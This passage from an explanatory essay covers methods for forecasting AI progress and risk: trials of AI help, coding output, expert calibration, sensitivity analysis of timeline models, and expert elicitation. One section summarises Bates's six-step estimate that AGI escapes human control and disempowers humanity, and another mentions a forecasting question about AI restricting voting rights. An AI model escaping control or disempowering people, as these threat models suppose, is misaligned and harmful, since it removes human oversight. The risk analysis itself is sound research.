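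Estimating the risk from biological weapons also requires a causal weight from laboratory skill to actual outbreaks. The same forecasters had put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and their median fell to 0.2% when they learned the results. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without. So they guessed that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, and no trial can test that guess.

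### From writing code to releasing software

AI can also speed up one stage of a job without adding much to the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It compared people who adopted AI tools with others who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows programmers' activity after they had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

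| Stage | Activity relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not. The apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

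This was not a randomised trial, and people might adopt AI tools just as they start a busy project. Matching on earlier activity reduces this problem. Demirer and colleagues also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, to check that the method didn't produce gains by itself. They could not observe most software that companies write for internal use. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a similar contrast using a different method. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised the quarterly output of code by only 3.6%.

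Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by human bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, combine it with the rest and decide to publish it. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, and the two substitute poorly for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification for illustration, the output of one stage is

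output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling X raises output by 21%. Multiplying X by ten raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by hardly any more.

A forecaster who models AI research using the figure for commits as the gain in finished research would therefore overestimate the acceleration. The size of the error depends on the human work that remains in research, such as choosing experiments, which GitHub data don't measure.

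### When experts guessed too low

Forecasts of what AI systems can do, by contrast, have often been too low. These are forecasts of outcomes, so they don't directly test a causal weight, but a forecaster who underestimates progress has probably underestimated something that drives it.

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

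The four questions are weak evidence of a general bias because they largely reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. In the same tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

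Later forecasters predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
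| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters had to look only a year ahead and could see recent scores, so it isn't clear that people had become better at forecasting AI in general. Their largest proportional error was on public concern, which they put at more than three times its actual level. They expected only about half the actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Their forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap came from underestimating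 growth, which was actually 4.8-fold.

Biosecurity experts have made errors in both directions on the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave an annual risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained certain capabilities, an odds multiplier of about 5. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same research, says that experts didn't expect those capabilities until at least 2030, although some already existed. But the later laboratory trial suggests that forecasters tend to overrate how much such capabilities help people.

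Such errors can offset each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 20% chance and thinks it would raise a risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. The overall forecast is 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.3%, or 0.54%. If the capability already exists but raises the risk only to 0.45%, the forecast is nearly right even though both inputs are badly wrong. Correcting only one input would make the forecast less accurate.

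### Predicting experiments in social science

Social scientists have tested experts' predictions of many more effects than AI researchers have. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid people online to alternate between pressing two keys for ten minutes, and varied how they encouraged them. They asked 208 academic experts to predict the effort under 15 incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. More senior and more cited academics did no better than others. As a group, experts predicted the size of the results better than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives.

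DellaVigna and Pope told the experts how hard people worked at three rates of pay, which gave the experts a scale for placing the other incentives. Nobody has that kind of help when guessing the effect of an unprecedented factor.

Forecasters did worse in a much larger field experiment. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise among about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but outside judges could not predict which would work best. In a later trial of text messages encouraging flu vaccination, neither experts nor laypeople identified the most effective message.

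Ranking programmes is hard when their effects are all small and similar, because chance also affects which one ranks first. The keyboard experiment included large differences in pay, which made ranking easier. Experts can also predict the sign of an effect more easily for a familiar incentive such as higher pay than they could for AI tools in 2025.

### Do the errors share a direction?

In both AI trials, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people doing real work. On most benchmarks, they underestimated progress or came close. They also underestimated revenue, which was almost twice what they had predicted, so these cases don't show that people generally overrate AI's usefulness and underrate its capabilities. The cases are also a poor sample. People remember the first programming trial largely because its result was surprising.

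A forecaster might still want to discount guesses about how much AI helps. Suppose someone thinks a factor would double the odds in the invented forecast of 30% by the end of 2035, raising the probability to 46%. Halving the effect on the log-odds scale lowers the multiplier from 2 to about 1.4 and the probability from 46% to 38%. The trials support some discount, but two trials with wide intervals can't determine its size. They also give no reason to discount guesses about other kinds of factors, such as a halt in training runs.

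For recursive self-improvement, even a perfectly measured effect from 2025 might not hold later. In the production-stage example, multiplying the incoming work by ten raised output by only 26% because human effort stayed the same. If AI also multiplied the effective effort at the human step by ten, output would rise tenfold. So an accurate measurement taken while people still do part of the work can greatly underestimate the effect once they no longer have to.

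Trials of individual workers also leave out feedback. If each improvement in AI leads to a further one r times as large, and r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the first improvement. If r is 0.3, the total is 1.4 times the first improvement, and raising r to 0.4 increases this only to 1.7. But if r is 0.8, the total is 5 times the first improvement, and raising r to 0.9 doubles it to 10. An error of 0.1 in measuring r therefore matters much more when r is close to 1. METR's interval for the returning programmers' task times, from 38% shorter to 9% longer, would be far too wide for a forecaster to work out whether r was nearer 0.3 or 0.8, even if r depended only on programmers' speed.

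## How does sensitivity analysis show which guesses matter?

Researchers can't measure every input to a forecast, and some inputs hardly affect the result. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how much a model's output changes when its inputs change, helps them decide which guessed inputs are worth measuring.

In the invented forecast of 30% by the end of 2035, the forecaster has allowed for self-improvement, regulation and chip supply, but may have misjudged how strong each one is. An odds multiplier for each factor corrects the misjudgement. The multiplier is centred on 1 (no correction), and its logarithm has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ln 2 for self-improvement, ln 1.5 for regulation and ln 1.2 for chip supply. This means the right multiplier for self-improvement has a 68% chance of being between 1/2 and 2.

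### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test moves one input across its plausible range and holds the others at their central values.

| Factor (illustration) | 90% range of its multiplier | Forecast when only this factor varies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 0.32 to 3.1 | 12% to 57% |
| Regulation | 0.51 to 1.9 | 18% to 46% |
| Chip supply | 0.74 to 1.35 | 24% to 37% |

Such a table is easy to read, and most published tests of AI forecasts take this form. But the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. For example, Kokotajlo got a five-year delay by assuming equal horizon doublings, but the delay shrank to about one year when he also assumed a faster recent trend.

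The test can even miss an important input. Suppose there is an even chance that developers halt their training runs, and an even chance that a halt would double the odds instead of halving them. A forecaster who starts from the case without a halt and changes only whether a halt would double or halve the odds will see no change in the result, and may conclude that the direction of the effect doesn't matter.

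Trying every combination would avoid this, but the number of combinations grows too fast. For a model with 33 parameters, like the AI Futures Model, testing just two values of each would take about 8.6 billion runs.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation tests a random sample of input combinations instead of every combination. The computer draws a value for each input from the range the forecaster chose, runs the model, records the output and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of outputs reflects uncertainty about all the inputs at once.

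A short calculation for the three multipliers gives the same answer. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the log-odds is 0.48 + 0.16 + 0.03, or about 0.68, and the standard deviation is 0.82. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, from −2.20 to +0.51, which converts to probabilities of 10% to 62%.

This range describes the forecasts the forecaster might give after learning the three multipliers. For now, their probability that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035 is still a single number.

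That single number is now about 32%, the mean of the simulated forecasts. Their median is still 30%. As with a single factor of unknown strength, the possible increases and decreases in probability don't cancel out.

Random sampling adds some noise. With 10,000 runs, an estimated probability of 30% would usually be within one percentage point of what an unlimited number of runs would give. More runs can reduce this error, but not errors in the ranges the forecaster entered.

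### Dividing up the variance

A simulation shows how uncertain the output is, but not which input is responsible. Variance-based analysis divides up the blame. If Y is the output and X is one of the inputs, the first-order index of X is

Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y).

E[Y|X] is the average output for a given value of X while the other inputs vary. To estimate the index, an analyst can sort the simulation runs by their value of X, cut them into slices and average the output within each slice. If the averages differ a lot from slice to slice, X matters. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of all the outputs.

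In the example, self-improvement accounts for about 71% of the variance in the log-odds, regulation for 24% and chip supply for 5%. Learning the exact multiplier for chip supply would leave the 90% range almost unchanged. If the forecaster learned that the multiplier for self-improvement was exactly 1, the range would shrink from 10%–62% to 17%–47%.

These shares add up to 100% because the three effects simply add on the log-odds scale. When one input changes the effect of another, the first-order indices add up to less than 100%, and an input can matter through the combination alone. The total index includes such interactions:

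E[Var(Y|all inputs except X)] / Var(Y).

It measures how much of the variance would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew everything except X.

The halt example shows how first-order and total indices differ. A halt is equally likely to shift the log-odds by +0.69 or −0.69, and without one the shift is zero. The average shift is zero whether or not a halt occurs, so the first-order index for whether one occurs is 0%. Its total index is 50%, because a forecaster who already knew the direction of the effect would still need to know whether a halt was coming. For the direction, the first-order index is 50% and the total index is 100%. An analyst who reported only first-order indices would advise against spending anything on predicting halts.

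### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development tasks. It is a good case to study because a reader can follow each guess through to the result.

One of its two equations describes software progress. As in the AI Futures Model, software efficiency grows faster when research output rises and more slowly as ideas get harder to find, and β sets how quickly they get harder to find. Research output depends on compute and human labour. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour when AI can do half of the tasks, and 100 times as much when it can do 99% of them. But extra labour has diminishing returns. With the values Kwa considers plausible, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply research output by only about 1.6 to 5.

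The other equation converts effective compute into automation. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it, which Kwa chose as a cautious assumption. Also to be cautious, he left out successively shorter horizon doublings and assumed that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work on the rest.

| Input | Kwa's guess |
|---|---|
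| Software progress in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that raises this share from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| β, how quickly ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of the combined returns to labour and compute | 12% to 35% |
| Combined returns to labour and compute (1 means that doubling both doubles research output) | 0.8 to 1 |
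| Research staff | doubling each year until 2029, then growing 10% a year |
| Compute | 2.6-fold growth a year until 2029, then slower |

Kwa describes these inputs as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. His simulation draws the uncertain inputs independently, with values near the middle of each range more likely than those near the ends. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

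To see which inputs matter, Kwa fixed one at a time, let the others vary at random and recorded the median date. This avoids the main weakness of the simplest test, whose result depends on a single setting of the other inputs. The median date depended most on β and on how quickly extra effective compute turns into automation.

A rough calculation shows why the speed of automation matters. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range and about 240 million times as much at the slow end. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year throughout (5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from hardware), this would take under three years at the fast end and seven and a half at the slow end.

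β has a similar effect on software progress. Once software efficiency has grown a hundredfold, keeping up the original pace takes about 4 times the original research output if β is 0.3, but 100 times if β is 1.

Labour's share of the returns made surprisingly little difference. Kwa explains that automation multiplies labour and developers also add compute quickly, so research output rises fast whichever gets more weight.

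Even the influential inputs have limited effects on their own. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. Slow automation delays it to 2036 only if the step from 50% to 73% takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. Dates after 2036 generally require both slow automation and a high β, so the chance of a late date depends partly on whether those two conditions tend to occur together. Kwa draws them independently, which assumes that they don't. If each condition had a 1 in 5 chance of occurring, both would occur 4% of the time if they were independent, and 20% of the time if they always occurred together.

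### Do other models point to the same guesses?

In the AI Futures Model, the input with the largest reported effect controls whether successive horizon doublings get shorter, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder by two decades. Kwa's model omits this input, so a sensitivity analysis of his model can't measure its effect. A ranking of inputs therefore applies only to the model that produced it, and a modeller can remove an influential guess from the analysis by choosing another structure.

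Some inputs also affect the forecast through the same quantity. The AI Futures team's basic sensitivity analysis identified five especially influential inputs, which became the main sliders on the model's website. The inputs for time-horizon growth all set how much effective compute an automated coder needs. In one test, making horizon doublings almost equal put the automated coder's arrival in January 2040. Leaving the doublings alone and raising the current doubling time to 9.5 months gave December 2039. Listing these two inputs as separate sources of uncertainty can hide that both express doubt about the same compute requirement.

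Less detail is available about Davidson's takeoff model, which followed his report on priors and simulates how AI gradually automates research and the wider economy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can change the model's inputs. The site summarizes 10,000 random samples and includes what Epoch calls a "superficial" analysis of which parameters matter. Epoch also repeats the simulation with a more aggressive range for one input, the compute needed to automate all economically productive tasks.

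Later data also provided a kind of sensitivity test. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that updating his model for faster growth in compute and algorithms brings the median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. As with Cotra's model, a measurable input moved the date by around a decade.

Epoch's GATE model uses a similar method. It starts from a compute requirement based on the human brain, then simulates how partial automation speeds up research. With median inputs it gives AGI in 2034, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Different inputs can produce the same date, so the closeness of 2034 to Kwa's 2032 is little evidence that the two models depend on the same guesses.

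Another Epoch model, the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute a language model would need before its scientific writing became indistinguishable from a human scientist's. Its median for transformative AI was 2033. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports rough tests in which the forecast was fairly sensitive to how much text an AI must produce without being detected, and to how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one to detect it. If a perfect judge needs 25 pages and a human needs ten times as many, the AI can fool the human for 250 pages with less compute than it would need to fool a perfect judge for that long.

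Forecasters have decent data on compute growth, but in each of these models they have to guess how much effective compute it takes to automate real work. The guess appears as a required time horizon in the AI Futures Model, as the speed of automation in Kwa's model, and as an amount of convincing text in the Direct Approach. More precise data on chip production would leave most of that uncertainty in place.

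### When the mean and the median disagree

In the invented forecast, the mean and the median differed by only two percentage points. They can differ far more when a model multiplies several uncertain probabilities, as Bates showed in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund. The essay is about the probability that AGI, once developed, escapes human control and causes a catastrophe.

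Bates used a chain of six steps, including whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether a misbehaving AI could go on to disempower humanity. Forty-two people gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers, one picked at random for each step. The result was below 3% in about 51% of the runs, so the median was just under 3%. It was 50% or higher in about 5% of the runs.

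Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four equally likely combinations give overall probabilities of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, with a median of 9% and a mean of 25%. Three of the four results are well below the mean because one low probability is enough to make the product small.

The mean is the right number for a decision that depends on whether the event happens. If someone faced many separate situations like this one, the catastrophe would happen in about 25% of them, not 9%. A precaution that would prevent the catastrophe and costs 10% of the damage is therefore worth buying, but someone using the median of 9% would turn it down.

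Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, not the ordinary mean or the median. A geometric mean averages the results on a logarithmic scale, so very low results strongly influence it. Before the simulation, Bates replaced answers of 0% with 1%. Replacing them with 0.01% would have lowered the geometric mean but hardly changed the ordinary mean.

With independent draws, the mean of the simulated products should be close to the product of the averages, 18.7%. Readers of the essay put the mean of the actual results at about 9.7%, and the reason for the gap isn't clear. Either way, the mean is several times the median of 1.6%. The Future Fund had named 3% as an estimate low enough to change its strategy. Only the median falls below that, and a decision about how much to spend on the risk shouldn't treat the median as meeting the threshold.

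Drawing the answers independently is a more serious weakness. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when parameters are correlated. In the two-step example, if the probabilities are always either both high or both low, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Someone who thinks AI is hard to make safe may well also think that a misbehaving system would be hard to stop. Picking each answer from a different person loses that link, which could be preserved by multiplying each respondent's own six answers before comparing them.

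Bates is right in arguing, more broadly, that the spread of results matters as well as any average. A world with a 1% risk calls for different policies than one with an 81% risk, so it may be worth finding out which one we live in before choosing a policy.

### What is it worth to learn a parameter?

Decision analysts can calculate the value of learning a parameter. They first work out the expected result of the best choice available now. Then they work out the result of the best choice for each possible value of the parameter, as if that value were known, and average those results. The value of learning the parameter is this average minus the first result.

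Suppose a government could spend $40 million on preparations that would prevent $100 million of harm if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035. To simplify the arithmetic, we vary one factor at a time, hold the other two multipliers at 1, and assume the factor's multiplier is equally likely to be one standard deviation above or below the centre. For self-improvement, the forecast is then either 46% or 18%, with an average of 32%. Without further information, the government should not prepare, because it would spend $40 million to prevent an expected $32 million of harm.

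If the government learned that the forecast should be 46%, it would prepare and pay $40 million instead of facing an expected loss of $46 million. If the forecast should be 18%, it would still do nothing. Learning the multiplier therefore saves about $6 million half the time, so it is worth about $3 million.

| Factor (illustration) | Possible forecasts | Value of learning it if preparation costs $40 million | Value if preparation costs $35 million |
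|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 18% or 46% | $3.1 million | $5.6 million |
| Regulation | 22% or 39% | nothing | $2.1 million |
| Chip supply | 26% or 34% | nothing | nothing |

Regulation accounts for 24% of the variance, but when the cost is $40 million, it isn't worth learning about on its own because neither possible answer would change what the government does. At $35 million, one of the answers would. Variance-based indices don't measure whether an answer would change the decision, so relying on them can lead funders to spend research money on a question whose answer nobody would act on.

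These values assume that a study reveals the multiplier exactly and in time. A real study would leave some doubt, so it would be worth less, and it might be impossible to carry out. Bates suggests that learning whether we live in a high-risk world could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions, but doesn't do the calculation.

Some of the influential inputs in AI forecasts could be measured. Kwa proposes estimating the speed of automation by running repeated trials of how much AI helps researchers, or by having older AI systems attempt the work people now give to newer ones. Epoch has described an experiment that could measure how much extra text human judges need. A trial that narrows the range for one of these inputs might be more useful than re-estimating an input nobody knows how to measure, even if that input's sensitivity index is larger.

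### Limits of the method

Every result so far depends on the ranges, which are also guesses. Suppose the forecaster was overconfident about chip supply and should have used a standard deviation of ln 3 instead of ln 1.2. Chip supply's share of the variance would rise from 5% to 65%, and self-improvement's share would fall from 71% to 26%. Using the original ranges, the forecaster would have ignored the factor that mattered most. Sensitivity analysis overlooks inputs like this one, about which forecasters are more certain than they should be.

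Forecasters rarely know how their errors are related, either. If all three errors in the invented forecast moved together, the 90% range would widen from 10%–62% to 5%–78%. If the errors about self-improvement and regulation always offset each other as far as their sizes allow, it would narrow to 20%–43%. Related errors also change what the indices mean. When all the errors move together, learning any one multiplier reveals the other two, so each first-order index is 100% and the three add up to 300%.

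The AI Futures Model includes some correlations, such as the one between how fast AI improves at coding and how fast it improves at research taste. In 17% of all simulations with Lifland's inputs, improving research taste accelerates progress at least as strongly as the AI 2027 model assumed. The share rises to 35% among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, partly because of these correlations. An early superhuman coder therefore tends to go with a fast transition to superintelligence.

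Kokotajlo, a co-author of the model, isn't sure that this is right. He points out that if full automation comes late, developers will have accumulated huge amounts of compute by then, and the transition might be extremely fast. So although the model's outputs for the date of automation and the speed of the transition are correlated, he is unsure whether later automation would make the transition slower or faster.

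Leaving a factor out of a model is a form of model error, and varying the inputs can't reveal that either. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down. Neither exception is an input to his simulation, so his analysis can't show how much a deliberate slowdown matters compared with β. A forecaster could add a slowdown as a ninth input, but would then have to guess how likely it is and what effect it would have.

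Other people might notice what a modeller has missed, but Sarma and colleagues report that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results of influential forecasting models, find coding errors or test how the forecasts change under other assumptions. These models usually come from a single team or person. Titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model was an exception, and it identified mistakes that the modellers then corrected. Sarma and colleagues want institutions outside the AI companies to do these checks routinely, as climate scientists and economists do with their models.

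They also want more models built from different starting points. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, and Davidson's model and GATE adopted Cotra's method of estimating the compute requirement. If several related models give dates in the early 2030s, they could agree because of an assumption they all inherited, and varying each model's inputs separately would not reveal that.

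## How are experts asked for such judgements, and how far can they be trusted?

The ranges in a sensitivity analysis often come from one person, the modeller. The obvious improvement is to ask several experts. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that analysts do this when data are missing and the decision is critical. But in an ordinary meeting, people tend to defer to senior colleagues or stay close to the first number mentioned. Structured expert elicitation is meant to avoid this by using a fixed procedure to obtain, check and combine numerical judgements.

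Suppose the United States merges its leading AI developers into a single government project. Nobody has done this, so its causal weight is a guess. The merger could bring transformative AI closer by pooling chips and researchers, or delay it through secrecy and bureaucracy. A facilitator who wants an odds multiplier has to specify which companies merge, when, and what event the experts are forecasting. The facilitator should also say that the government acts for reasons unrelated to how advanced AI has become, so that experts don't treat the merger as evidence that transformative AI is close.

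### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same background material and privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. This continues until the estimates settle or the planned rounds run out. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years.

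The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains it for practitioners. Experts first research the question alone. Each then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Next they see one another's answers and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and check whether they understood the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these with a formula.

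The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) requires the group to agree. Members write down their own judgements, discuss the differences, and then settle on one probability distribution that an impartial observer could reasonably hold after listening to them. A good argument can therefore sway the group even if few members make it, but so can a forceful speaker, and the facilitator has to tell the two apart.

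Experts' estimates usually converge between rounds, but this doesn't show that they have become more accurate. In a cybersecurity study that Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, the spread of human experts' estimates fell by about a quarter from the first round to the second. Some experts may have corrected a misunderstanding, while others may have moved towards the average. The first-round answers are therefore worth keeping as a record of how much the experts disagreed before they influenced one another.

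### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA often weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each question, an expert typically gives a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

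The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how easily chance could explain the expert's misses. If each of an expert's 90% ranges really has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the chance that three or more out of ten will miss is about 7%. The chance that seven or more will miss is only about 1 in 110,000, so an expert with seven misses is almost certainly overconfident. The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can avoid misses by making every range very wide. The model multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold, and weights the others in proportion to the product.

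Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. The experts served on professional panels on subjects such as public health and engineering. A panel will probably include several people whose ranges are much too narrow, which is part of the case for weighting experts' judgements.

Weights look good on the questions used to set them, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested them on other questions. They set the weights with 80% of a study's test questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of the two scores in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification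 and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies and 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies.

Performance weights had the advantage because they produced narrower, and so much more informative, ranges. On the questions held back, their statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and 0.5 for perfectly calibrated ranges. The added information more than made up for the lower accuracy. That trade-off suits an engineer who needs a usable estimate better than a forecaster whose main fear is overconfidence about something unprecedented.

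Earlier tests gave mixed results. One researcher left out a single question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain. A second team used the same approach twice and found a significant advantage only once. Cooke argues that this approach is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in predicting the same question. This is a fair point, but Cooke also co-wrote both favourable reviews.

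There is better evidence that some experts are more skilled than others. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel and measured how much the shuffled "experts" differed in performance. If skill didn't persist from question to question, the real experts should have differed by about as much. The real experts differed far more, and the probability of this happening by chance was below one in a million.

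### Where would the test questions come from?

One of the test questions asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Doing well on it is probably some evidence that an expert's other estimates of food contamination are good. But analysts can rarely check this, because they seldom observe the quantities they need experts to estimate. Published tests of the classical model therefore show that good performance on some test questions predicts good performance on others, and analysts have to assume that it also predicts good performance on the real question.

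This assumption is much weaker for the merged AI project. A good test question would have to be about AI, have an answer soon, and require the same skill of estimating the effect of something nobody has tried. Questions about next year's benchmark scores meet the first two conditions but test whether people can extend a trend. Randomised trials of AI tools are closer, but researchers have collected forecasts for very few of them, whereas the 33 studies each used between 7 and 17 test questions. Sarma and colleagues say that AGI forecasting in general lacks resolved forecasts for judging calibration.

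The choice of test question could reverse the weights. In the biology trial, virologists would have received the least weight of any group of forecasters if the groups had been scored on success rates, and the most if they had been scored on the effect of AI.

Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding. Without enough relevant test questions, weighting the experts equally is safer because it at least doesn't reward skill at a different task.

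### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts estimate that the merged project would multiply the odds of transformative AI by 3, 1 and 0.4 respectively. Applied to the invented forecast of 30% by the end of 2035, these multipliers give individual forecasts of 56%, 30% and 15%. The panel's forecast depends on how the facilitator combines them.

| Pooling rule (illustration) | Pooled multiplier | Forecast |
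|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the multipliers | 1.47 | 39% |
| Average of the three probabilities | 1.18 | 34% |
| Geometric mean of the multipliers | 1.06 | 31% |
| Geometric mean, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.76 | 43% |
| Geometric mean, with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.64 | 22% |

The arithmetic mean of multipliers has a serious fault in that its result depends on how the facilitator phrases the question. If the facilitator had asked about the odds *against* transformative AI, the same experts, with the same beliefs, would have answered 1/3, 1 and 2.5. The mean of these is 1.28, which lowers the forecast to 25%, whereas asking about the odds in favour gives 39%.

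Both the geometric mean and the average of probabilities avoid this. The geometric mean is the ordinary average on the log-odds scale, and another advantage is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. If everyone then learns something that doubles the odds, the geometric mean gives 48% in either order. Averaging probabilities gives 50% if the facilitator pools first and 48% if the experts update first.

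Averaging probabilities makes more sense if one expert has the right account of the merger and nobody knows which one, as with the patterns of regulation in the earlier example. It also limits the influence of forecasts very close to 0% or 100%, which can dominate an average of log-odds. The choice of weights matters far more here than the choice of rule. The two rules differ by only three percentage points, while moving the largest weight from the first expert to the third lowers the forecast from 43% to 22%.

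A pooled multiplier close to 1 also makes the merger look unimportant, although two of the three experts think it matters a lot. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the merger would want to see the 56% and 15% figures as well as the average.

Combining experts' ranges can also introduce errors. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging the probability distributions instead gives a range that covers both views, from about 0 to 11. According to Colson and Cooke, averaging the ends produced ranges that failed a test of statistical accuracy in 18 of the 33 studies.

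Experts' ranges are useful even to someone who only wants a single number. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the true answer, 200. Across 570 such predictions, averaging the medians gave errors about 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the combined distributions with experts weighted equally, and about 1.65 times as large as doing so with experts weighted by performance.

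### Asking what would change an expert's mind

Forecasters can also ask experts which future events would change their views. In *Conditional Trees*, a paper for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with 3 superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given an earlier event in the tree.

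The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions whose outcomes can later be checked. One was whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's rights by 2030, such as by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event happened and if it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, a measure of how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. A question about an almost impossible event therefore scores low, even if the event would change the forecaster's belief a lot.

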